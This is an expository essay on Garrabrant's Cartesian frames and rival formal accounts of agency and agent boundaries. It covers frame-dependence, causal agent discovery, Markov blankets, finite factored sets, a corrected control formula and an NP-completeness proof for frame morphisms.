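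A supporter of the framework can answer that it was never meant to pass such a test. Shah warns readers not to expect a result that tells us how to look at a neural network and find the agents in it. I accept that answer, but if being a frame is no sign of being an agent, then the abundance of frames is no sign that agents lack real boundaries. Shah's remark that nobody should model the atmosphere as an agent relies on something outside the matrix, whether that is the atmosphere's lack of goals or just the uselessness of modeling it that way. Goals and the like may themselves depend on the describer, and Abel and colleagues argue that they do.

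### Does physics allow these frames?

One early reader of Garrabrant's posts raised an objection from physics. The fundamental laws appear to be reversible, so two different complete states of the world never develop into the same state. If a row gives the complete physical state of the agent at the start, and a column gives the complete state of everything else, then different pairs lead to different worlds, and each world determines the row and column that produced it. Frames in which different pairs lead to the same world, as in the coarse climate example, must therefore describe the world in less than full detail. But if W is a simplified description made to suit one agent, it's not clear why we should keep W fixed when we compare different agents.

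There is a good reply to part of this objection. The splits for Ana and for her team both suit the same simplified worlds, and we learn something by comparing them. Rows can also be policies instead of physical states, as in C2, where two policies can lead to the same world because they differ only in what the agent would have done in other weather.

However, the objection is stronger than the reply suggests when the worlds are complete physical states. As we found earlier, an agent with a real choice observes nothing of interest if the worlds record which option it chose. For the agent to observe anything of interest, someone therefore has to choose a simplified W.

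We got the four umbrella worlds by asking about an umbrella and about rain, so we had already divided the situation into two parts before we counted any splits. This weakens the starting point of the argument that no split is privileged. The eight splits are all the one-to-one ways to divide that description, but they can't show that the situation itself has no natural divisions, because the description may have left them out or taken them for granted.

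Physics doesn't automatically determine the right parts either, even if we take particles or regions of space as the basic objects. In quantum mechanics, a system's Hilbert space, the mathematical space of its possible states, can be factored into subsystems in many ways. In *Consciousness as a State of Matter*, Tegmark (2014) asks why conscious observers perceive one particular factorization, and calls this the quantum factorization problem. He looks for an answer in further principles about information, integration, independence and dynamics. Whether or not those principles succeed, he treats the lack of a unique factorization in the formalism as a problem to solve, whereas the argument that no split is privileged takes the lack of a unique split as settling the question.

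### Frames made of rectangles

Garrabrant suggested one condition that might rule out some frames. He thought more could be proved about frames that are a "partition into rectangles", where the cells containing any given world form a rectangle once we reorder the rows and columns suitably. Formally, if a₀·e₀ = a₁·e₁, then a₀·e₁ is that same world too. He describes the condition as roughly requiring the worlds to be detailed enough to fit the division into agent and environment.

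The condition does exclude some frames. In the coarse climate example, "neutral" occupies two diagonally opposite cells, so the atmosphere fails. Alice's frame for the button also fails when the worlds are just yes and no, because "yes" fills three of her four cells. If only two worlds appear in the matrix, the only frames that pass, up to equivalence, are the one where the agent decides between them and the one where the environment does. The team of Alice and Bob passes if nobody else can press the button, so at that level of detail the condition allows the team but not Alice alone.

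The preference disappears when the worlds include who pressed. Alice's four cells then contain four different worlds, so her frame passes too. The atmosphere's frame also passes when we use the four detailed worlds. Any frame will pass if the worlds are detailed enough to specify both choices, because each world then appears in only one cell. The condition therefore tests whether W suits a split, and when a frame fails, we can always add detail to W and keep the split.

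The condition rules out none of the umbrella frames. All eight one-to-one splits pass, including the one in which leaving the umbrella at home makes the sun come out. C2 also passes, because each of its worlds appears in only one column. Transposing a matrix turns rectangles into rectangles, so a frame passes exactly when its dual does. We can therefore never use the condition to determine which side is the agent.

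## Do other formal accounts of agency depend on where the line is drawn?

We can't tell from a bare matrix which side is the agent, or whether either side is one. Other formal accounts of agency also use causes, probabilities or goals, so we might be able to use them to derive a boundary that a Cartesian frame has to assume. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that whoever applies any such account will still have to make a choice.

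Abel and colleagues start from a definition that Barandiaran and colleagues published in 2009. A system has agency if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. Abel and colleagues argue that before we can check these conditions, we have to decide where the boundary lies, which causal variables to consider, what counts as a meaningful goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. They call these four commitments together a reference frame. To judge whether a thermostat is an agent, for example, we have to decide whether "the thermostat" includes the heater, and whether keeping the room at 20°C is a goal or just what the device does.

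A Cartesian frame describes only the boundary and the options on each side. It assumes that the agent's choices are its own, and it contains no goals. But it has an exact definition, so we could prove that moving Ben out of the team never gives the team control of anything new. Abel and colleagues leave the definition of a reference frame, and a formal proof of their claim, to later work. Without that definition, we can't calculate how a verdict about agency changes from one reference frame to another.

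### Boundaries in reinforcement learning

Abel and colleagues illustrate the choice of boundary with Niels Bohr's example of a person wielding a stick, which Anna Harutyunyan also discusses in a 2020 essay, *What Is an Agent?* Depending on the activity, we might count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. Someone feeling their way through a dark room uses the stick almost as a longer arm, while someone painting the stick does not. In this example, the boundary moves because the person's activity changes, which is a fact about the world and not about whoever describes it.

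They cite a proposition from Jiang as mathematical support for the claim that the optimal policy and the Bellman error depend on the boundary. The proposition is instead about whether an agent that learns by choosing from a set of candidate value functions can tell from data if the set contains the optimal one. For some sets, however large the sample, there are problems on which no algorithm can tell noticeably better than by guessing. The proof compares a world where each reward is a coin toss with one where a hidden rule fixes the reward for each situation. If no situation comes up twice, the data look the same in both worlds.

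Jiang does establish the claim about the boundary elsewhere in the paper. In the smallest example, a program faces situation A or situation B with equal probability. It has only one action, which earns 1 in A and 0 in B, and a processing step discards information about which situation it is in. If that step belongs to the agent, the environment has two situations, worth 1 and 0, but if it belongs to the environment, there is one situation, worth 0.5 on average. The program's only candidate value function is 0.5 everywhere.

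The Bellman error measures how far a value function is from satisfying the equation for optimal values, in which an action's value is its expected reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Nothing follows the action in this example, so the error is the gap between the program's estimate and the expected reward. The mean squared error is 0.25 when the description has two situations and 0 when it has one. The program earns an average reward of 0.5 under either description. Given unlimited data, the standard theorem guarantees an average of at least 0.5 under the one-situation description but only −0.5 under the two-situation description, which is useless because rewards are never negative.

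The optimal policy can change too. Suppose a player wins a game with probability p, which is at least 0.5 and depends on how they play. Jiang redescribes the ending so that the game moves to state A with probability p and otherwise to state B, and the player wins by pressing the button that matches the state. A player who can't tell the states apart should play to raise p and then press A. A player who can tell them apart can always win, so their earlier play doesn't matter. Anyone imitating the second player might learn nothing about how to raise p.

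These two players are related to the final state as the agents of C1 and C2 are related to the weather. Redrawing the boundary has changed what the player can see, and we can't choose that for a real player. Jiang also considers an extreme case called "boundary 0", in which the state available to the agent includes the simulator's random-number generator. Nothing is then random, and the optimal policy belongs to an omnipotent player who knows every random event in advance. Jiang points out that no realistic agent could observe these events ahead of time. Abel and colleagues mention the same range of choices, noting that the boundary could include the random-number generator and every layer of a neural network, or only the last few layers.

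So the boundary affects which ideal player we compare the program with, but not the expected return of a fixed policy or what many learning algorithms do. Jiang calls the boundary a subjective choice once we have fixed the functions that the program can use. However, those functions determine which situations the program can tell apart, and that is not subjective. Jiang obtains guarantees that are the same at every boundary by referring only to the functions' values on data the program would naturally meet. In the small example, the guarantee is 0.5.

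### Finding agents by experiment

It seems possible to test whether a system is the source of its own actions. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. By this definition, a rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider.

The main example in *Discovering Agents* is a mouse that can go left or right on ice. It goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left with probability 0.3. If we instead put the cheese on the left with probability 0.9 and let the mouse learn this, it will choose left. We then repeat this change in the cheese's position after cutting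 the link between the mouse's choice and where it ends up. If the mouse no longer responds to the change, it must have been responding because of what its choice could achieve. The paper's algorithm then labels the mouse's choice a decision and the cheese its goal.

This experiment can distinguish C1 from its dual, which no test on the matrix could do. A person who wants to stay dry would stop carrying an umbrella if umbrellas began to leak, but the weather would not change its pattern if rain began to have different effects. Besides a set of worlds, the experiment requires a list of variables and, for each variable, a mechanism that we can change and a way for the agent to learn of the change.

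The labels depend on the list. Kenton and colleagues show this with the blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer that someone builds from it, and whether its readings are correct:

| Variables in the model | Decision | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| blueprint, thermometer, correctness | blueprint | correctness |
| thermometer, correctness | thermometer | correctness |
| blueprint, thermometer | blueprint | thermometer |

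Abel and colleagues conclude from this work that we can find an agent under one plausible choice of variables and none under another. The thermometer is not such a case, since all three models contain a decision, and we can trace each decision to the same designer. Kenton and colleagues' treatment of thermostats is closer to one. If a heater started to cool the room, an existing thermostat would behave as before, so it is not an agent. The thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because designers who knew the heater would do this would have built the thermostat differently. But these are two different systems, so both verdicts can be true. In the comments on *discovering agents*, the forum post that announced the paper, one of the paper's authors says something similar about a spinal reflex, which would be different if humans had evolved in a different world.

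*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) offers a better example in support of Abel and colleagues. Kenton and colleagues' algorithm finds an agent in a model that includes mechanism variables but not in essentially the same model without them. The paper treats this as an arbitrary feature of the method and removes it by defining goal-directedness for ordinary causal models, which have no separate mechanism variables. This fix suggests that the dependence came from the method, not from agency itself.

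The number of agents is less stable, because it can change with the model's level of detail. An actor-critic program learns using two parts: a critic, which predicts the reward for each action, and an actor, which picks the action that the critic rates highest. In a detailed model there are two agents, one trying to predict accurately and one trying to get high ratings from the critic. In a coarser model there is one agent, which tries to get reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both models as correct at their own levels of detail, but reject a third in which only the critic is an agent, because it wrongly implies that the program isn't trying to influence the reward.

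Kenton and colleagues' algorithm also reports a single agent when a human and a robot share a goal, which they count as a mistake. It would presumably do the same for Ana and Ben if both cared only about the team winning. The experiment works well for finding the goal of a decision, but it isn't enough on its own to separate one decision-maker from another.

### Goals and adaptation

Every system behaves as if it had some goal. Abel and colleagues point out that a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20°C could have the goal of doing so, and that all behaviour is optimal if the reward for everything is zero. They conclude that we need some further principle to pick out the meaningful goals.

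Empty goals are easy to exclude. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) note that anything counts as an agent with a constant utility, since that description predicts nothing and so is never wrong. They call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings of the mechanisms around it, a requirement the broken thermostat fails.

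Harder cases remain, such as someone who carries an umbrella in the rain and may want either to stay dry or to protect a new coat. Lending them an old coat would help us find out which. Abel and colleagues themselves say that behaviour leaves the reward open "without intervention". Part of the problem is therefore a lack of evidence, which doesn't imply that there is no fact to discover.

For adaptation, they follow Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. A person who carries an umbrella whenever it rains, and never otherwise, changes their behaviour with the weather but always follows the same rule. Whether we call this person adaptive depends on whether we mean a change in behaviour or a change in the rule. Once we say which, everyone should give the same answer.

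### Relative or arbitrary?

Abel and colleagues' main claim is that agency depends on "arbitrary commitments", but their arguments show only that there are several plausible choices. Total income and income per person are both plausible ways to compare how rich two countries are, and they can give different answers. Total income is the better guide to how large an army a country could pay for, and income per person is the better guide to how its people live. Since the choice depends on the question, it would be odd to call it arbitrary.

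The claim is also too broad. The paper concludes that any measurement of agency needs a reference frame, but claims only that "there exist cases" in which the source of action depends on the choice of variables. Even if each condition for agency depends on the frame, the combination of them might not. For example, if no plausible choice of variables makes a rock the source of its own motion, the rock isn't an agent, however readily we attribute goals to it.

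They also leave open how to choose a reference frame, and suggest comparing frames by their power to predict or explain. They have made a good case that, for many systems, a verdict about agency is relative to a reference frame, but we can't tell whether the choice of frame is arbitrary until we know whether any principle for selecting one succeeds.

Nobody seems to have published a direct reply. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) only lists the paper in a footnote among recent contributions on AI agency. In *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026), whether something is an agent also depends on choices about how to describe it: what we count as outside it, which large-scale objects we recognise, how far ahead we look, and which policy maintains the object. *Six Birds* accepts this relativity but denies that it is an "arbitrary observer effect", because the choices specify the level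 we are describing. It compares systems only when these choices match.

The science writer Philip Ball, whose work Abel and colleagues use, holds that agency is a real property of living organisms. In *DiFrisco and Gawne response*, Ball compares it to a phase transition, which is real even though it arises from interactions between molecules. We can't describe freezing in terms of a single molecule, so we need a particular level of detail to describe it, but whether a pond has frozen is still a fact.

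### Markov blankets

One proposal is to let statistics choose the boundary. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that screens off the inside of something from the outside. *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency* (2024) writes η for the external part of a system, μ for the internal part and b for the boundary, and requires that

P(η, μ | b) = P(η | b) P(μ | b).

Once we know the state b of a Markov blanket, learning about the inside gives us no further information about the outside. Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets as a tool for inference. Karl Friston's free-energy principle holds that organisms act to minimise surprise, and it uses Markov blankets to define where a thing ends.

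In the earlier example, the chance of rain is 0.3 and the forecast is right with probability 0.8. Suppose the agent never carries an umbrella after a forecast of sun, and carries one nine times out of ten after a forecast of rain. If we see the agent with an umbrella, the probability of rain rises from 0.3 to about 0.63. But if we have already heard a forecast of rain, the probability is about 0.63 whether or not the agent has an umbrella, so the forecast is a Markov blanket between the umbrella and the weather.

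The definition of a Markov blanket adds probabilities and a list of variables to the set of worlds, and the choice of variables again matters. If we record only the umbrella and the weather, the two are correlated and no recorded variable screens them off. If we also record the forecaster's barometer and the radio broadcast, each of these is a blanket between the weather and the umbrella. The equation is also unchanged when we swap η and μ, so it doesn't determine whether the person or the weather is on the inside.

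Real organisms have many blankets too. *Environment-Centric Active Inference* (2024) mentions those around cells, organs and the whole body. Engineers who apply the theory to a robot design the blanket themselves. They normally start from the robot, but the paper proposes starting from the environment.

Beck and Ramstead's *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) leaves less to the designer by using an algorithm to search data for blankets. According to *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026), the algorithm finds whichever blanket the data most strongly support, with no guidance about what the blanket should mean or do. This is a drawback for someone designing a cup, who wants the surface that makes the cup work, but it is an advantage for our question because a privileged split must not depend on our purposes. Someone still has to choose what to measure, though,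 and Beck and Ramstead's classification of objects by their blankets is specific to an environment.

Bruineberg and colleagues make a more basic criticism. According to *The empire strikes back* (2021), they distinguish "Pearl blankets", which belong to a scientist's model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be boundaries in the world, and they accuse researchers of crediting Friston blankets with a legitimacy that only Pearl blankets have. *The empire strikes back* replies that both are the same construct, applied in one case to static inference and in the other to random processes over time. This may be right about the mathematics, but it doesn't show that a pattern of independence in a model corresponds to a real boundary. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) defends a more modest view, on which a blanket may usefully approximate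 an actual boundary, such as the one between a cell and its surroundings. In that case the cell's membrane makes the boundary real, and the statistics help us find it.

### Systems that make their own boundaries

A cell produces its membrane, and the membrane holds together the chemicals that produce it. Enactivists, who trace agency to the way living things maintain themselves, make this a condition of being an agent. *An Enactivist Approach to Human-Computer Interaction* (2025) requires that the system create a semipermeable boundary and that a network of reactions inside the boundary keep reproducing it.

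Barandiaran and colleagues' definition of agency requires a system to distinguish itself from its surroundings, as Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) explain in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*. If another agent had to draw the line, someone would have to draw a line around that agent too, and so on without end. Abel and colleagues adopt this definition but begin with an observer who decides which entity to talk about. The definition's requirement weakens that first step considerably, because although we have to pick a cell before we can measure it, its membrane was already there.

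The extra structure here is a physical process that continues over time. Requiring it rules out many candidates, including the atmosphere and whatever determines whether the umbrella matches the weather, because neither makes a membrane. But a human body and each of its cells may all qualify, so the facts would determine several boundaries. The condition also excludes thermostats and chess programs, which makes it too strict for anyone who wants to count a chess program as choosing its moves.

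A boundary that keeps an organism alive may also be the wrong one for analyzing its decisions. Swarup (2025), in *Agency in the Age of AI*, observes that people extend their thinking into their environment, for example by using computers, so an attacker can interfere with their thinking by hacking the computer. An analysis that drew the boundary at the skin would classify the hack as a change in the environment. To include the computer, we have to decide which processes count as the person's thinking, which is again a choice of variables. Ohmura and colleagues take the distinction between system and environment as given and ask how an action can begin inside the system.

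### Boundaries that help us predict

Daniel Dennett's test is whether it is useful to understand something as an agent. Assuming that a person wants to stay dry helps us predict what they will do with an umbrella, even in weather we have never seen them in. But we gain nothing by assuming that the atmosphere wants a hot world, because physics gives us more reliable predictions. To apply the test, we need goals and some behaviour to predict, in addition to the worlds.

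Laurent Orseau and colleagues made this precise in 2018 by asking how far an objective lets us compress a description of a system's behaviour. Kenton and colleagues raise two problems. A single yes-or-no choice is already too short to compress. The method also considers only what a system actually does, so the rock that fits the pipe looks like an agent. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* also relies on predictive accuracy, but it measures accuracy in a causal model and gives a degree of goal-directedness instead of a yes or no.

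Ohmura and colleagues object to the whole approach because predicting behaviour doesn't identify the mechanism behind it, and because observers who assume different levels of agency may reach different conclusions. How useful a goal is for prediction certainly depends on what other methods are available. A being that could track every particle in the person's body might have no use for "it wants to stay dry". But for a given set of variables and a given rival method, we can measure how much the goal improves prediction, and the result may differ from what we expected.

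Jørgensen and colleagues apply this test to groups, whose members form a collective agent if treating their joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts what they do. They also explain that the coarse model of the actor-critic program is legitimate because it is a valid causal abstraction of the detailed one, which means roughly that intervening and then simplifying gives the same result as simplifying and then intervening. Causal abstraction is stricter than Garrabrant's coarsening, which only relabels worlds. It allows the two-agent and one-agent models to both be correct without implying that every model is.

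They then measure how far different voting rules turn a set of voters into one agent. For voters like Jack, Kate and Luke, the answer would depend partly on how they count the votes, which is a fact about the group, and partly on what we mean by rational. Jørgensen and colleagues show that a group can fail to be a collective agent if we require it to make the best response to its circumstances, but qualify under a different standard of rationality.

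## How has the framework been checked, extended and used?

In his posts, Garrabrant often gives "Trivial" as the whole proof of a claim. Ramana Kumar tested some of these claims by formalizing them in higher-order logic, a language precise enough for a computer to check each step of a proof. He found that one was false.

### A wrong formula

The claim concerned the sum of two frames, whose agent chooses which of two positions to occupy. An early version of the fourth post said that this agent controls exactly the properties that at least one of the original agents controls:

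Ctrl(C ⊕ D) = Ctrl(C) ∪ Ctrl(D).

Kumar's counterexample has only two worlds. We can read them as a proposal passing or failing, and his two frames as seats on two-member committees. On committee C one vote in favour is enough, and on committee D both members must agree:

| | the other member votes for | the other member votes against |
|---|---|---|
| on C, vote for | pass | pass |
| on C, vote against | pass | fail |
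| on D, vote for | pass | fail |
| on D, vote against | fail | fail |

A member of C can ensure that the proposal passes but can't prevent it, while a member of D can prevent it but can't ensure it, so neither controls anything. But someone who may choose either seat controls whether the proposal passes, because they can join C and vote for it or join D and vote against it.

Garrabrant deleted the formula and called the episode "the danger of 'Trivial' proofs". His first versions of the theory dealt only with what agents can ensure, and for that the formula is right. Each row of the sum comes from C or from D, so

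Ensure(C ⊕ D) = Ensure(C) ∪ Ensure(D),

and the same holds for Prevent. To control a property, though, an agent needs one row that ensures it and another that prevents it, and these may come from different frames. The correct set therefore also contains any property that one agent can ensure and the other can prevent. Products don't have this problem, because their agent can ensure only what both original agents can, and intersections combine without leaving anything over.

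Even the formula for Ensure has an exception, the null frame, which has no rows and no columns. Each column of the sum of C and D pairs a column of C with a column of D, so if D is null, the sum has no columns. Any row the sum gets from C then ensures every property, including impossible ones.

Readers found other slips of this kind. In the tenth post, Garrabrant claimed that externalizing V changes nothing if all the agent's options already agree about V in every column. This is false for an agent with no options. Such an agent has no groups of rows to choose from, so there is exactly one plan, the empty one, and externalizing V gives the agent an option it didn't have. Garrabrant added the condition that the agent has at least one option.

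### How far did the formalization get?

Kumar also ran into a size problem, because he needed the frames over W to form a set, and they can't if frames may be arbitrarily large. If they did form a set, we could build a frame from any collection S of frames by using the members of S as the agent's options. Different collections would give different frames, so there would be at least as many frames as collections of frames. This is impossible because, by Cantor's theorem, every set has more subsets than elements.

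Kumar asked whether anything would be lost by allowing only finite frames. Garrabrant thought not much would be, though he might later want infinite frames for game theory, where a player can mix two actions with any probability between 0 and 1. Sums, products and tensors of finite frames are finite, so the restriction doesn't affect them. But ⊥, the frame whose agent picks the world, has one option for each world. If the set of worlds W is infinite, ⊥ is excluded, and so is the definition of a subagent that relies on it.

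*Cartesian Frames* thanks Kumar, but it still allows infinite frames and presents only a fragment of the theory. Kumar doesn't seem to have published how many of the twelve posts he formalized. Another reader encoded an introductory example in Avalog, an experimental theorem prover, and described the result as very basic. The theory has had careful readers, but there is no good reason to think a computer has checked all of it.

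### Generalised models

Stuart Armstrong compared frames with his own generalised models. A generalised model consists of a set of features, such as a room's temperature, a set of possible worlds described by those features, and a probability distribution that may cover only some of those worlds. A relation connects two such models by matching worlds in one with worlds in the other.

A morphism between frames looks quite different, since g runs forward and h runs backward. But we can turn it into a relation between cells. Let (g, h) be a morphism from C to D, and relate the cell (a, e) of C to the cell (b, f) of D when b = g(a) and e = h(f). Related cells always contain the same world, because

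a·e = a·h(f) = g(a)⋆f = b⋆f.

As long as C has a row and D has a column, we can also recover g and h from the relation.

The match is weaker once probabilities are included. In the natural morphism from C1 to C2, which gives the agent a view of the sky, the two new policies in C2 don't correspond to anything in C1. If we require corresponding situations to have matching probabilities, the agent in C2 must never use the new policies. A morphism between frames means that one agent could do whatever the other can, while a relation that preserves probabilities also limits what the agents actually do.

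### Finite factored sets

Garrabrant next developed the theory of finite factored sets. A factorization of a finite set S is a set B of partitions of S, each with at least two parts, such that if we pick one part from every partition, exactly one element of S lies in all the parts we picked. The partitions in B are called factors, and the pair (S, B) is a finite factored set.

For the umbrella worlds, "umbrella" and "rain" form a factorization because each pair of answers picks out exactly one world. Adding "match", the question of whether the agent has an umbrella exactly when it rains, would break the factorization, because no world fits the answers "umbrella", "rain" and "no match".

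The history of a partition is the smallest set of factors that settles which of its parts we are in. With "umbrella" and "rain" as the factors, the history of "umbrella" is just {umbrella}, while the history of "match" is {umbrella, rain}. Two definitions follow:

- Two partitions are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common.
- One partition is no later than another if its history is contained in the other's. It is strictly earlier if the other's history also contains something more.

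So "umbrella" and "rain" are orthogonal and neither comes first, but both are earlier than "match". If we choose "match" and "rain" as the factors instead, "match" is earlier than "umbrella". The order in time depends on the factorization, and the independence test we applied to the umbrella worlds is a simple way to choose one. A theorem supports using such tests by showing that two partitions are orthogonal exactly when they are independent under every probability distribution that makes the factors independent. There is also a conditional version, which applies once we know the answer to another question.

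The sets have to be finite because some questions about infinite sets have no history. Suppose a set contains all infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, with one factor for each digit, and we ask whether a sequence contains only finitely many 1s. We can answer this without knowing the first digit, or even the first million, but not without knowing any digits. The question has no history because a history is the smallest set of factors that settles a question, and here there is no smallest set.

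### From frames to factored sets

Garrabrant told Daniel Filan in a 2021 AXRP interview that he had finished the work on frames dissatisfied with their basic ingredient, the function from A × E to W. Writing the agent's and environment's options as a product assumes that we can change one while holding the other fixed. He wanted to derive this independence from something simpler, and his attempts led him to orthogonality.

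We can see the change by rewriting a frame as a factored set. Let S be the set of cells in the frame's matrix, and let the factors be "which row?" and "which column?". The worlds give a partition of S, with two cells in the same part if they contain the same world. In Shah's climate example, "neutral" becomes a part with two cells. This works for any finite frame in which each side has at least two options, but the factored set doesn't record which factor was the agent.

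Garrabrant also told Filan how he would carry the idea of a subagent over to factored sets. For Cartesian frames, C is a subagent of D if every morphism from C to ⊥ passes through D. In a factored set, the condition would be that D screens off C from the world, meaning that C is orthogonal to the world given D. He imagines a team that discusses things in private and affects the world only through its official output. Once we know the output, we learn nothing more about the world from what one member said.

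Unlike the original, this version is symmetric between the subagent and the world. Suppose C is Alice's choice about the button, D is what Alice and Bob do together, and the "world" is whether anyone presses. D determines both of the others, so Alice is a subagent of the team. But if we exchange Alice and the world, whether anyone presses also counts as a subagent of the team. Garrabrant acknowledged that something may be lost. Filan asked whether restricting what counts as an agent would break the symmetry. Garrabrant agreed that it could but saw no good reason to add a restriction, since he was partly trying to avoid deciding what counts as an agent. He also said he felt more confused about how to define an agent than he had before factored sets.

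Factored sets handle predictions better. Suppose a Go player foresees the result of a move and makes the move because of it. Garrabrant treats an accurate prediction as a less detailed version of the result. The factors that determine the result also determine the prediction, so the prediction comes no later than the result. This avoids the loop that arises if we treat the prediction as an effect of the result, where the prediction causes the move, the move causes the result, and the result causes the prediction. A prediction that is sometimes wrong isn't a function of the result, so Garrabrant's argument doesn't apply to it directly.

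### Who has used frames?

Very few people have used Cartesian frames, as far as the published record shows. The clearest case is *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (Marks, 2024), which treats language models as simulators that internally represent ways a real system could be, including any agents in it. The paper models agents as frames because frames separate an agent from its environment while still allowing the agent to be part of the world.

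To describe several agents at once, Marks adds dimensions to the matrix instead of combining frames by sums, products or tensors. The football match with Ana, Ben and their opponents would become a 2 × 2 × 2 block of worlds. This is a convenient way to store the example, because we can get Ana's frame or the team's frame by deciding which dimensions belong to the agent. But when Marks applies the idea to simulators, the paper keeps the matrix and drops the distinction between agent and environment that frames were designed to study. It calls the distinction an unnecessary complication and treats everything simulated as one kind of thing.

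Marks also adds a weaker form of control. An agent can "manage" a property if, given how the other agents are likely to behave, it can make the property hold with a probability at or above a chosen threshold. Suppose Ana expects Ben to wait with probability 0.9, and she wants exactly one of them to run. If she runs, she succeeds with probability 0.9 whatever the opponents do. With a threshold of 0.8, she can manage this property, though she can't ensure it.

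Under the weaker notion, Ana and Ben can each apparently bring about what the other is preventing, which is impossible for guarantees in frames. Suppose Ben expects Ana to run with probability 0.9 and wants to prevent the outcome in which exactly one of them runs. If he runs too, he also succeeds with probability 0.9 by his own estimate. The contradiction arises because each treats the other's choice as a random event, so adding a threshold to the definitions isn't enough to give a theory of probabilistic control.

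*Categorical Foundations of AI Agents* (Wang, 2026) uses category theory to describe software agents built on language models, but it doesn't cite Cartesian frames or Chu spaces. Its basic objects are collections of labelled actions, some of which must happen before others, and it takes its algebra from the study of processes that run at the same time. Its morphisms map actions to actions and labels to labels, both in the same direction, with no counterpart to the backward map on environments in Cartesian frames. Wang studies how an agent's steps fit together once someone has specified the agent, whereas Garrabrant wanted to compare different ways of specifying it.

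### A language with parts missing

Shah reviewed the framework favourably soon after it appeared. People in AI safety had long discussed where to draw the boundary around an agent, and he thought this was the first good formalization of the question. He especially liked that it allowed different boundaries to be compared. He warned readers not to expect a method for finding agents inside a neural network, and nothing published since has turned the framework into one.

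One of Shah's tests for a foundational theory is whether someone can explain its main results without difficult notation. Frames mostly passed, since he could reconstruct convincing arguments for many of the theorems without reading their proofs, though he says such arguments should convince us less than proofs do. Kumar's counterexample supports this caution. It disproves the plausible claim that someone who may take either of two positions controls exactly what the occupant of one or the other controls.

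Garrabrant and his co-authors listed much of what the theory still lacks. The most important item is probability, which later work has only partly added. Marks's thresholds don't show how probabilities interact with morphisms, subagents or changes of boundary. Factored sets have a well-developed connection with probability, but that connection is for inferring structure from data, and Garrabrant told Filan that he didn't expect to work with probability much himself.

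Garrabrant also suggested, but did not develop, a change to the definition of observation that could bring in game theory. Under the current definition, an agent can't observe what it controls, because it could always do the opposite. Under the changed definition, the agent would respond to a probability, and its response would have to vary continuously with that probability. An agent that tries to do the opposite of what it observes would then carry its umbrella with probability 1 − x when it observes that it will carry it with probability x, which is consistent if x is a half. Two players could similarly respond to each other's mixed strategies without contradiction.

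*Cartesian Frames* says that preferences should be easier to add, and the snack example already replaces worlds with levels of enjoyment. One reader hoped that frames could also distinguish goals about the world from goals about an agent's own inputs. Wanting to be dry is a goal about the world, but someone who wants only the sensation of being dry would be just as happy with a drug that produced it. Whether the sensation counts as an input depends on the boundary, so frames seem a reasonable way to study the difference, but nobody appears to have done so.

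The problem of logical uncertainty also remains open. The account of predictions in factored sets may help with agents that reason about themselves, but it provides no way to include a world in which the millionth digit of π is different. No one has written the better categorical foundation that Garrabrant hoped a specialist would supply. He had worked out much of the category theory for factored sets but left it out of his presentation, partly because he trusted his taste in that subject less and partly so that readers would need fewer prerequisites.

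Nobody seems to have published an answer to his question about how hard it is to find morphisms, but deciding whether one exists between two finite frames is NP-complete. A proposed morphism is easy to check, since we only have to compare a·h(f) with g(a)⋆f for each a and f. We can show that finding one is hard by translating a known NP-complete problem into frames. The problem is to decide whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour.

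Let the columns of D be the points, and let the columns of C be all pairs of a point and a colour. The rows are as follows:

- C has a row that gives the name of the point in each column. D has a row that gives each point its own name, and no other row of D contains names. A morphism must therefore send each point to a pair containing that same point, so h chooses a colour for every point.
- For each line, C has a row that shows the colour in the columns for the line's two ends and a blank everywhere else. D has six rows for that line, one for each way to give its ends two different colours, with blanks elsewhere.

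A morphism must send each row of C that represents a line to a matching row of D, which exists only if the line's two ends have different colours. So a morphism from C to D exists exactly when we can colour the network this way. For a triangle, C has four rows and nine columns, D has nineteen rows and three columns, and there are six morphisms, one for each colouring. Unless P = NP, no method can quickly decide for every pair of large frames whether one agent is at least as strong as the other, though small frames like those for umbrellas and buttons are easy to compare by hand.
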